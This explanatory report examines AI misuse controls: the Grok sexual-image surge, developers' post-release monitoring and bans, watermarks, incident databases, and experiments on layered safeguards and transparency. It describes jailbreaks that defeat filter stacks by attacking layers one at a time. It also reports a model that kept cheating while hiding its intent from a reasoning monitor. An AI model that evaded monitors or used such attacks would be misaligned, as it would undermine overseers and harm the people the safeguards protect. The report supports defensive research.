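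On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. A press article in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it produced in the previous nine days. These counts include harmless images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children.

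On 9 January, X restricted the feature to paying subscribers. Verified users had made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' sample before this change and virtually all afterwards. A payment record might deter some people or help police find them, but subscribers could still make abusive images. AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the restriction without removing the ability to make such images. On 14 January, X announced further measures to prevent Grok from undressing real people, as the journalist Mahima Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

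Between 25 December and 1 January, around half of the sampled images showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. The sharp fall suggests that they worked, but the paywall had also changed who was using the feature, and the craze was fading. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* cites an analysis that put the peak at 199,612 requests on 2 January, a week before the first limit. No single change can therefore be credited with the fall, which also does not measure how many abusive images the limits prevented.

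*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, notes that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana was far less visible than abuse of Grok, and suggests that even basic filters can help. ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before it makes an image, and Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. But the comparison is rough, because Grok posted its images in public, where researchers could count them, while abuse of a private chatbot is much harder to see.

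The new limits did not cover every way to use the same model. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the version on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the group was still finding Grok-generated images of people who appeared to be children. Anyone blocked on X could therefore switch to the website or app, but no published count shows how many did.

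Blocking new images also did not remove the old ones. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found in its sample were still accessible on X. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts that contained them.

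## Whether monitoring after release catches misuse

A filter usually checks one exchange at a time, so it can miss a harmful project that someone spreads over many ordinary-looking requests. Monitoring covers what an account, or a group of accounts, does over days or weeks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used it to find spies, fraudsters and propagandists among their users. But neither company has shown what share of misuse its monitoring catches, and some of the people they banned returned within days.

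### From a log to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of the Claude models, divides the work into detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting and strengthening. The table uses slightly different steps to show where the process can fail.

| Step | What the developer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Stores requests, answers and account details | Anything it has agreed not to keep, and anything people do elsewhere |
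| Automated flags | Uses software to pick out suspicious activity | Harmful projects made up of ordinary requests |
| Grouping | Links accounts that share payment details, network addresses or habits | People who use stolen accounts or resellers |
| Human review | Works out what is going on and who is behind it | Cases that no flag brought to the reviewers |
| Ban or report | Closes accounts, and may tell the authorities or other companies | Software and text that the person has already taken away |
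| Feedback | Uses the case to improve filters and training | Methods that nobody has caught yet |

Flagging works worst when each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers and write to them, as part of a scheme to evade European trade controls. A request for a quote looks much the same whoever sends it. In another case, a Chinese app studio advertised its dating apps as fully human but had Claude play invented people on them. The instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and nothing in the conversations revealed how the studio made its money. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people.

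An account doesn't always correspond to one person. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some hackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model, so their activity appeared in the logs under a legitimate customer's name.

Investigators then have to decide whether the activity is misuse. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. When misuse is rare, most alarms can be false, so a developer that skipped this step would ban many honest users. The findings can also improve earlier controls. Anthropic used its weapons investigations to improve its safeguards, and recently launched new classifiers for weapons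 development and high-yield explosives.

### Privacy rules and zero-retention contracts

European data protection law requires firms to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Some business customers go further and negotiate zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their requests and answers after responding. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't read the conversation later or compare it with earlier ones.

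In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and at evading the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid the content of its traffic by using a zero-retention service. Its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, which is probably how investigators learned so much about the platform.

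Anthropic concludes that providing advanced biology help safely will require retaining some data and checking who the users are. However, stored conversations can leak. Pupils may tell a homework app about bullying or illness, and the app firm would be right to delete most of that quickly. It could keep only flagged exchanges for longer, but it would then have no record of any misuse it failed to flag. It might also remove pupils' names before sending questions to the developer. This would protect the pupils, but the developer might then see a whole school as a single user.

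### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't represent ordinary misuse.

| Area | Cases described | How Anthropic says it found them |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 6 | Not stated |
| Covert influence | 9 | 7 through its own investigations or detections, 2 through outside tips |
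| Surveillance and related hacking | 10 | Not stated |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 4 through its own investigations, 2 not stated |
| Biology | 5 | 1 through a blocked request, 4 not stated |
| Dating fraud | 1 | Not stated |
| Copying Claude's abilities | 7 companies | Not stated for each case |

The phrase "its own investigations" does not specify what first aroused suspicion. The two outside tips were important. One came from OpenAI and concerned a Kenyan campaign. The other, from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, led Anthropic to a Russian operation that broadcast propaganda daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic rated the reach of eight of its nine influence cases, and this one had the highest rating.

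OpenAI published several shorter reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven operations, mostly scams and covert propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds two groups of accounts, probably from China, that criticised American data centres and tariffs. In August the company banned accounts running scams from Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published later that month, describes an operation that investigators found after looking into some AI-generated social media posts. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October, covers Russian and Iranian operations.

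Neither company regularly says how long misuse lasted before it acted. Anthropic's cases give some idea:

- A hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys.
- Criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks.
- A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.
- A Russian team began work on a drone swarm in mid-May, so Anthropic took at most three and a half months to stop it.

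One group of hackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ban three weeks after an attack like that can protect only later targets.

### Why a count of bans doesn't measure harm prevented

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study. A larger number next year could mean more misuse, better detection, or the same people using more accounts. Anthropic says that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning, and quickly moved to a second pool when those were gone.

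A count of bans also leaves out everyone the developer missed. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel writes that the most encouraging part of Anthropic's report is that the company detected and disrupted the attempts it describes. Those detections are good news, but the report can't cover operations that Anthropic never noticed.

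A developer can use outside tips to estimate roughly how many misuse operations its monitoring misses. If outsiders reported 40 operations and the developer had already flagged 30 of them, its monitoring would be catching about three-quarters of the kind that outsiders notice. It might catch a smaller share of better-hidden operations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a figure in its 2026 misuse reports.

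Some operations would have achieved little even without a ban. Researchers rate influence campaigns on the six-point Breakout Scale, where One means the content stayed within a single community on one platform. Anthropic rated four of its eight cases One or Two, and OpenAI rated the activity in its June report One. An early ban may have kept some of these campaigns from finding an audience, but nobody can tell which. OpenAI's impact estimates for scams are also uncertain, because they come mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

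Other operations carry on without the model. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local computers with a different model. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian front organisation in Latin America published mostly original research by local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The staff remained in place after the organisation's ChatGPT accounts were banned.

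Misuse can also move to another model. The operator of the virology platform regained access within days of the May ban and then changed its software to send sensitive biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. The bird flu researcher also had to use less protected models, but these were Anthropic's own weakest models, and the company estimates that they gave mostly clerical help.

### How a limit on tries helps

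Bans are more clearly useful against someone who needs many attempts to get a forbidden answer. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, banning the account after five attempts limits the person's overall chance to about 23%, but each new account gives them five more attempts.

| Accounts used | Total attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 23% |
| 2 | 10 | 40% |
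| 5 | 25 | 72% |
| 10 | 50 | 92% |
| 29 | 145 | More than 99.9% |

The last row uses the number of accounts that the fake-news producer in Bangladesh had. To make new accounts harder to get, OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations in the Cambodian case, and Anthropic can require proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse. Neither measure is foolproof. One group in Anthropic's report had automated creating verified accounts on other companies' services, and another person had a stolen key that was already tied to an identity.

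The monitor also has to detect the attempts. If it flags only half the failed ones and the developer bans an account after five flags, the person's chance of success rises to about 39%. But a permanent limit of five flags would be unfair to heavy users. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, an honest customer would reach the limit after about 5,000 requests. The developer could avoid most of these wrongful bans by counting only recent flags or by having a person check the flags before a ban.

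### Watermarks, labels and detectors

Once text or an image leaves the developer's service, other people have to recognise where it came from. A text watermark helps them by slightly biasing the model's choice of words. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before the model generates each word, and the model chooses green words more often. Anyone who knows the rule can count the green words in a text and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

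Suppose the rule marks half the vocabulary green each time. A 200-word essay by a person should contain about 100 green words. An essay with 130 almost certainly came from the model, because chance would produce that many in fewer than one human-written essay in 50,000. Now suppose a pupil replaces half the words in that essay, so that chance determines whether each replacement is green. The expected count falls to 115. About one honest essay in 50 would also reach that count, so a teacher who used it as the threshold for 500 honest essays would wrongly accuse about ten pupils.

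Image watermarks have a similar weakness. In a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team removed about 96% of the invisible watermarks with little loss of image quality. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often switch off the software that adds the watermark.

Developers can instead attach a signed record of a file's origin, which websites can use to label it. This works only if every company that handles the file preserves the record and shows it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. Many developers also didn't mark their output adequately. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025 and found adequate watermarking in 38% and labels for deepfakes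 in 18%.

Detectors that look for AI writing without relying on a watermark can be unfair as well as inaccurate. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average they wrongly classified 61% as AI-written. Those detectors are now old, but a school should want strong evidence that a newer one is better before using it to punish anyone.

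Even a perfect label would prevent only some kinds of harm. It could stop a voter from believing a fake speech, but a fake sexual image can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Public incident databases

Incident databases collect harms from many companies' products, including cases that developers did not publish themselves. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies heavily on news coverage. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024.

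That count is a tiny fraction of what happened. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI that year, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The two totals aren't directly comparable, since one database entry may cover many victims and several reports may concern the same image, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. Online services also have a legal duty to report child abuse material they find, while most other AI harms reach a database only if someone chooses to report them.

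News coverage also distorts trends, since recorded incidents may rise because journalists have become more interested in AI. If a pupil were hurt after following the homework app's advice, the case would probably appear in hospital records long before it reached a public database, and hospital staff might never learn that an app was involved.

### Field evidence from sexual deepfakes

Researchers can also compare how people use different models and ask whether the developers' choices explain the differences. Kamachee and colleagues did this with three generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a popular site for sharing models and AI-made images. The second generation was the one Stability AI trained with a strict filter on adult images. The company appears to have relaxed the filter for the third, SDXL.

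| Generation | Strict filter on adult images | Civitai search results for three sexual terms | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | No | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | Yes | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The search results, which make the filter look almost completely effective, exaggerate its effect because few people used the second generation for anything. Judging by the ratios, it had only about 930 non-sexual adaptations, compared with roughly 76,000 for the first. The fall from 49 to 20 sexual models per 100 others is therefore a fairer measure, though it may understate the effect if the filter is what drove people away.

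Sexual use fell when the filter was added and rose when it was apparently removed. This is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't prove that the filter was responsible. Users also complained that version 2.0 was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models' design or in users' preferences may have contributed. In addition, they counted all sexual content as a proxy for images made without consent.

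Showing that the filter reduced abuse overall is harder still, because many people kept using the first generation. Civitai's rules led to similar displacement. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, the site banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and upload them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Nobody has reported how many people moved to Hugging Face to use them, so the ban's net effect is unknown.

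Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles are worthwhile even when determined people can get around them. They cite research on online piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. They think the effect could be stronger for sexual deepfakes, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. This is plausible, but the piracy result may not carry over, because someone who gives up on a pirated film can buy a legal copy, while a teenager who gives up on one deepfake tool may try an easier one.

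The same team found a similar concentration among video generators. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the search results for ten open-weight models on three sexual Reddit forums, but only 16% on three general ones. Alibaba had said in a single sentence that it filtered inappropriate material from all its training data. It gave no details, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the filter was weak, users had trained the missing abilities back in, or Wan was simply the best model available. They asked all ten developers for more information about their safeguards, and one sent a brief reply.

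## Whether several controls together protect more than one

Several experiments have tried to measure how much protection an extra control adds. It usually helps, but often much less than it would if the controls failed independently, because attacks that defeat one control tend to defeat similar ones too. If three controls each missed 10% of attacks, and getting past one made it no easier to get past the others, only 0.1% of attacks would succeed. This calculation is the main argument for defence in depth. The experiments try to fill a gap noted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

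### Independent and shared failures

If controls with miss rates *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the combined protection depends on independence. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, they would all fail 10% of the time, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

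Most systems probably lie in between. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) gives a formula for controls with a common weakness. If a share *s* of attacks defeats all three controls through that weakness, and the controls fail independently on the rest, the share that gets through is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃, where each *m* is the share of the remaining attacks that one control misses. When *s* is 2% and each control misses 10% of the remaining attacks, about 2.1% of all attacks get through, some twenty times as many as without the common weakness.

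| | No shared weakness | 2% of attacks exploit a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three controls, each missing 10% of other attacks | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| Add a fourth control of the same quality | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| Halve the miss rate of all three controls | 0.0125% | 2.01% |
| Halve the shared weakness | – | 1.10% |

When controls share a weakness, adding another control or improving the existing ones achieves almost nothing, and only reducing that weakness makes much difference. Testing the three controls separately would show that each misses about 12% of attacks, but not that they miss some of the same ones.

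Engineers in other fields have long dealt with common-cause failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends barriers that rely on different physical signals, technologies or power sources.

### Where shared weaknesses come from

Eslamimehr notes that layers may share training data, base models, policies and infrastructure. For example, a developer might build an output filter from a smaller version of the model it guards. If both learned little Ukrainian, a question in Ukrainian might get past both. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably miss the same unusual wording, and every filter based on a company's policy may miss a topic that the policy doesn't mention.

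Hiring separate teams doesn't fully solve this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard problems. Later researchers found the same pattern in code written by different AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Other research found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes one leading model a weaker check on another.

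A launch deadline can also weaken several controls at once, because a company in a hurry may cut short its refusal training, test its filters less and leave its monitoring team understaffed. Dung and Mai include unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety among seven conditions that could make different alignment techniques fail together. They tentatively conclude that many techniques share such conditions, although their analysis is theoretical and concerns making a model behave well more than filtering out misuse.

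### Testing pairs of controls

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly tested whether controls are independent, using gates that decide whether an AI agent may take an action, such as deleting a database. Yang compared a set of 174 text-matching rules with four language models acting as judges on 560 actions that a gate should block.

| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
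|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed about as many of the same actions as independent controls would have. The two judges missed nearly five times as many of the same actions as would be expected if they were independent. Yang also calculated that pairs of judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent controls, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little.

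A control's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to a system with other controls. When Yang added cloud computing rules to the rule set, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but a system that combined it with three AI judges caught no more dangerous actions, because the judges were already catching those cases.

The result for rules is encouraging but fragile. It rests on only seven joint misses, and Yang says the data don't establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't designed for. Nobody in the study tried to evade the rules, and an attacker who knew them could write an action that matched none.

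Some of the overlap arises because certain attacks are hard for any judge to assess. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the estimation method. Buying every filter from a different supplier would not remove this part.

### Attacks on whole systems

An attacker can also design an attack for the complete system. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) put filters before and after a small open-weight model and tested the system with clearly harmful requests. Standard attacks never succeeded. Attacking the layers one at a time and combining the results succeeded 71% of the time. An attack developed without access to the target system still worked 33% of the time.

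The filters in this test refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate few commercial services would accept. In that respect the test favoured the defender, yet a perfect score against standard attacks was very weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined seven safeguards around an older open-weight model, Vicuna-7B. These included a check for odd text, two probes of the model's internal activity, and a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers.

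| Safeguards in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The best of the six weaker safeguards | 65% |
| All six weaker safeguards | 57% |
| The guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% |

The six weaker safeguards gave some protection when combined, but less than the researchers expected. They predicted that 47% of attacks would beat the combination, based on which requests had defeated each safeguard separately, but 57% did. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

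The full system refused honest users' requests much more often than expected. With the guard model alone, the system refused 26% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The full system refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 requests that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. Since adding six safeguards to the guard model barely changed the attack success rate, a firm facing this attack would clearly have done better with the guard model alone.

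That advice might not hold for another attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to rewrite the harmful requests, 19% got past the guard model, even though this attacker had about a thirtieth as many tries. The best reason to keep a second control may be that nobody knows which attack will come next, but the second control must stop attacks that the first one misses.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, found that checking the model's answers added more protection than a second instruction about its input. Without protection, a small Qwen model gave harmful answers to 34.0% of prompts on a fixed list. Adding an instruction about how to treat the user's text reduced this to 20.3%, and a second instruction reduced it only to 18.3%. A check on the finished answer then cut it to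 9.7%. Both instructions depend on the model obeying them while it reads the attacker's text, which the output check doesn't read.

When an attacker had ten tries at each harmful task, the attack success rate against all these measures together rose from 9.7% to 45.0%. Attacks on a Llama model with the same protection succeeded much less often, at 11.7%. The protected model did the output check by rereading its own answer, so the check worked poorly if the model was bad at recognising harm.

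All these experiments used small models, and most used public lists of harmful requests. The exact percentages probably won't apply to a leading commercial service, whose developer can train far better filters and ban persistent attackers. The finding that separate or standard tests overstate a combination's protection is more likely to apply, since expert testers have also broken commercial systems with layered controls.

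### Removing one control at a time

Switching a control off and repeating the test can mislead even when no other control overlaps with it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) shows that the result can depend on what the system does without the control. The paper studies a gateway that blocks obvious attacks with simple checks and sends borderline prompts to an AI classifier. With the classifier off, the gateway could let those prompts through, block them all or leave the decision to another stage.

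In tests on 25,000 prompts, switching off the classifier changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on this choice. The researchers then left it on but replaced its verdicts with a fixed answer, and found that the verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. Installing a much stronger classifier barely changed the results, because the gateway blocked nearly every borderline prompt regardless of the classifier's verdict. A firm could therefore have spent heavily on improving the classifier for almost no benefit.

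This problem may affect much of the published evidence. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences. For 16 of them, researchers had measured the contribution of parts of the system by removing or isolating them, but only one study fully stated what happened to the prompts that the missing part would have handled.

Comparing lifecycle stages is harder still. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, built a system that combined data filtering, training in safe answers, filters on questions and answers, and an automated attacker that looked for remaining gaps. The training produced the largest reported gain, cutting the share of harmful prompts that got through the whole system from 59.7% to 3.0%.

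This is good evidence that the training helped their 8-billion-parameter model, but not that training is generally the best place for a control. Meng and Zhang measured the data filter by how many research papers it removed, from 0.46% at its loosest setting to 70.4% at its strictest. They compared settings for the question and answer filters on only 60 prompts. The middle setting caught 60% of the harmful prompts and flagged 7% of the harmless ones, while the strictest caught 73% and flagged 43%. None of these figures measures how many attacks would have succeeded if the developers had spent the same effort elsewhere.

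The filters and the safety training may also share a weakness, because Meng and Zhang used their filters to screen the training examples. If the filters missed some kind of harmful answer, the training examples might have contained it.

### How controls strengthen or weaken one another

Controls work best together when each stops attacks that the other can't. The main gap in data filtering is that a filtered model can still use facts supplied in a prompt, and circuit breaking covers this gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid circuit breaking but not filtering, and that the two together resisted some attacks better than either alone. The combination still fails against someone who both fine-tunes the model and supplies the facts, but a developer can prevent the fine-tuning by keeping the weights private.

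Image generators benefit from a similar combination. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their clean-data model with a safer text encoder (the part that interprets the prompt), its unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%.

Data filtering can also help an output filter, because a model that has to work out information missing from its training data produces more suspicious text for the filter to catch. Account bans help by limiting the number of attempts. In the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, most of the rise from 9.7% to 45.0% came from repeated attempts, so closing an account after two or three attempts would have preserved more of the protection.

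A badly placed control can make later ones useless. Bayoumi and colleagues first had a classifier decide which prompts needed protection, so as not to inconvenience honest users. It wrongly cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts, and the system then applied no other defence to them. Those prompts accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

Training a model on a monitor's scores can also make the monitor less effective. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning. A developer may therefore do better to keep at least one monitor out of training, even though its scores would be useful for training.

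People can also weaken the combination by relying on someone else's control. Suppose the developer's refusals miss 20% of harmful requests, the app firm's filter misses 10%, and the two fail independently, so 2% get through. The developer then halves its miss rate to 10%. Reassured, the app firm loosens its filter to reduce complaints, and the filter now misses 25%. The share that gets through rises to 2.5%, even though the developer's model has become safer.

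Referring cases to a human reviewer carries the same risk. One of Yang's AI judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Counting those referrals as successes made the judge's miss rate look unusually low, at 1.4%. The rate rises to 9.8% if nobody is available to review them.

### Where to spend the next unit of effort

A firm with a limited budget should direct its next effort to wherever it would reduce the remaining risk most, which may not be the weakest control. The table shows a developer that faces 1,000 serious attempts a year to get weapons instructions and can afford to improve one control. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the controls fail independently.

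| Control improved | Miss rate, closed model | Successful attempts, closed model | Miss rate, open-weight model | Successful attempts, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | – | 760 |
| Data filtering | 80% to 60% | 30 | 80% to 60% | 570 |
| Refusal training | 50% to 40% | 32 | 95% to 94% | 752 |
| Output filter | 10% to 5% | 20 | 100% to 100% | 760 |

For the closed model, the money should go to the output filter, even though it is already the strongest control. For the open-weight model, it should go to data filtering, because attackers who have the weights can run the model without the output filter and remove most of the refusal training. They can also escape monitoring and account bans, so several controls fail for the same reason.

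The best choice changes as the developer spends more. If a second round of work on the closed model's output filter cut its miss rate only from 5% to 4%, it would prevent four more successful attempts, while the improvement to data filtering would now prevent five. If another 20 attempts a year were succeeding through a weakness common to all three controls, halving that weakness would prevent about ten. The developer would first have to find the weakness, which is a good reason to pay testers to attack the complete system.

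Controls also do harm when they refuse honest users. On the Qwen model, with ten tries allowed, the simplest instruction that Bayoumi and colleagues tested reduced attack success by 11.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of harmless prompts refused, compared with 2.9 for the full set of measures. The output check caused only 16 of the full system's 49 refusals of harmless prompts, so keeping that check and dropping some of the instructions might prevent more attacks for each harmless prompt refused.

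Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances from existing methods over more reliable ones that fail in the same circumstances. Yang's results support this for filters. Adding a rule set to an AI judge worked better than adding a second AI judge, even though the rule set was less accurate than the second judge. If the homework app already has an AI filter, a short list of rules about dangerous recipes might therefore add more protection than a second AI filter, at least until the pupils work out what is on the list.

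## Who can see which part of the lifecycle

A firm can direct its next effort to where the remaining risk is greatest only if it knows how often each control fails. None of the three companies behind the homework app knows this for the whole chain. The developer knows how it taught the model to refuse, the teaching-software firm knows which exercises it used for fine-tuning, and the app firm knows what pupils type. Each could learn more by asking the other two, but they often have reasons not to answer.

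### What each actor knows

The table gives the usual position when a model passes through several firms. "Published" means whatever earlier firms have chosen to make public.

| Actor | Training data | Safety training | Test results | Later changes | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All of it, though nobody has read it all | Everything | Its own, in full | Those made on its own service | Traffic on its own servers | Cases that someone reports |
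| Adapter | Its own examples | Published details | Its own and published ones | Its own | Little | Little |
| Deployer | Published details | Published details | Its own and published ones | Its own filters and instructions | Its users' conversations | Complaints |
| Host of an open-weight model | Published details | Published details | Published ones | Which version it runs | Traffic, if it keeps logs | Complaints |
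| User | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Their own conversations | What happens to them |
| Regulator | What firms hand over | What firms hand over | What firms hand over, and some government tests | Little | Little | Complaints and official statistics |
| Outside researcher | Published details and public datasets | Published details | Their own and published ones | Public copies of open-weight models | Public posts and donated chats | News and court records |

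Those at the start of the chain know the most about why a model behaves as it does, while those at the end know the most about the harm it causes. Suppose the pupil makes the gas and ends up in hospital. If the parents complain, the app firm can read the conversation, but it can't tell whether the model always gave such answers, fine-tuning weakened its refusals, or the app's own instructions caused the problem. The developer could help find out by asking the original model the same question, but only if someone told it about the incident.

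### What developers publish

Firms later in the chain depend on what developers publish, and developers appear to be publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, such as whether the developer names its five largest sources of licensed data or reports major security incidents. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its distribution and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

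Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Apart from computing power, these topics match the columns at the two ends of the table. Someone trying to trace a harm to its cause therefore has the least public information about both.

Part of the fall comes from a harder test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the team made several indicators harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But harder indicators alone probably don't explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37 when Amazon lost only 2. Some companies also withheld facts they had disclosed in earlier years.

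A developer can publish a model's weights without explaining how it made the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 points. Most companies reported test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so the teaching-software firm can't tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had seen the questions in training.

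Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which tracks what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosing information to selected recipients instead of the public. The *International AI Safety Report* found that even private sharing is limited, both among companies along the chain and with policymakers.

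### Research before and after release

Companies' published research also concentrates on the early stages. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They sorted the papers with help from an OpenAI model. Company papers increasingly dealt with alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems in deployed models, such as bias, declined.

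Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers addressed high-stakes matters such as medical and financial use, misinformation, persuasion or costly errors in computer code. Companies' wish to avoid bad news is probably not the only cause, because academics would then have filled more of the gap. Strauss and colleagues point to a second cause, that only companies hold the conversation logs, incident reports and fine-tuning data that such research needs.

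The percentages come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which can miss papers that use other words. The study also leaves out the safety reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with their models. A company may study its users closely and not publish the results. Those results would help the company's own products, but not a firm that builds on its model.

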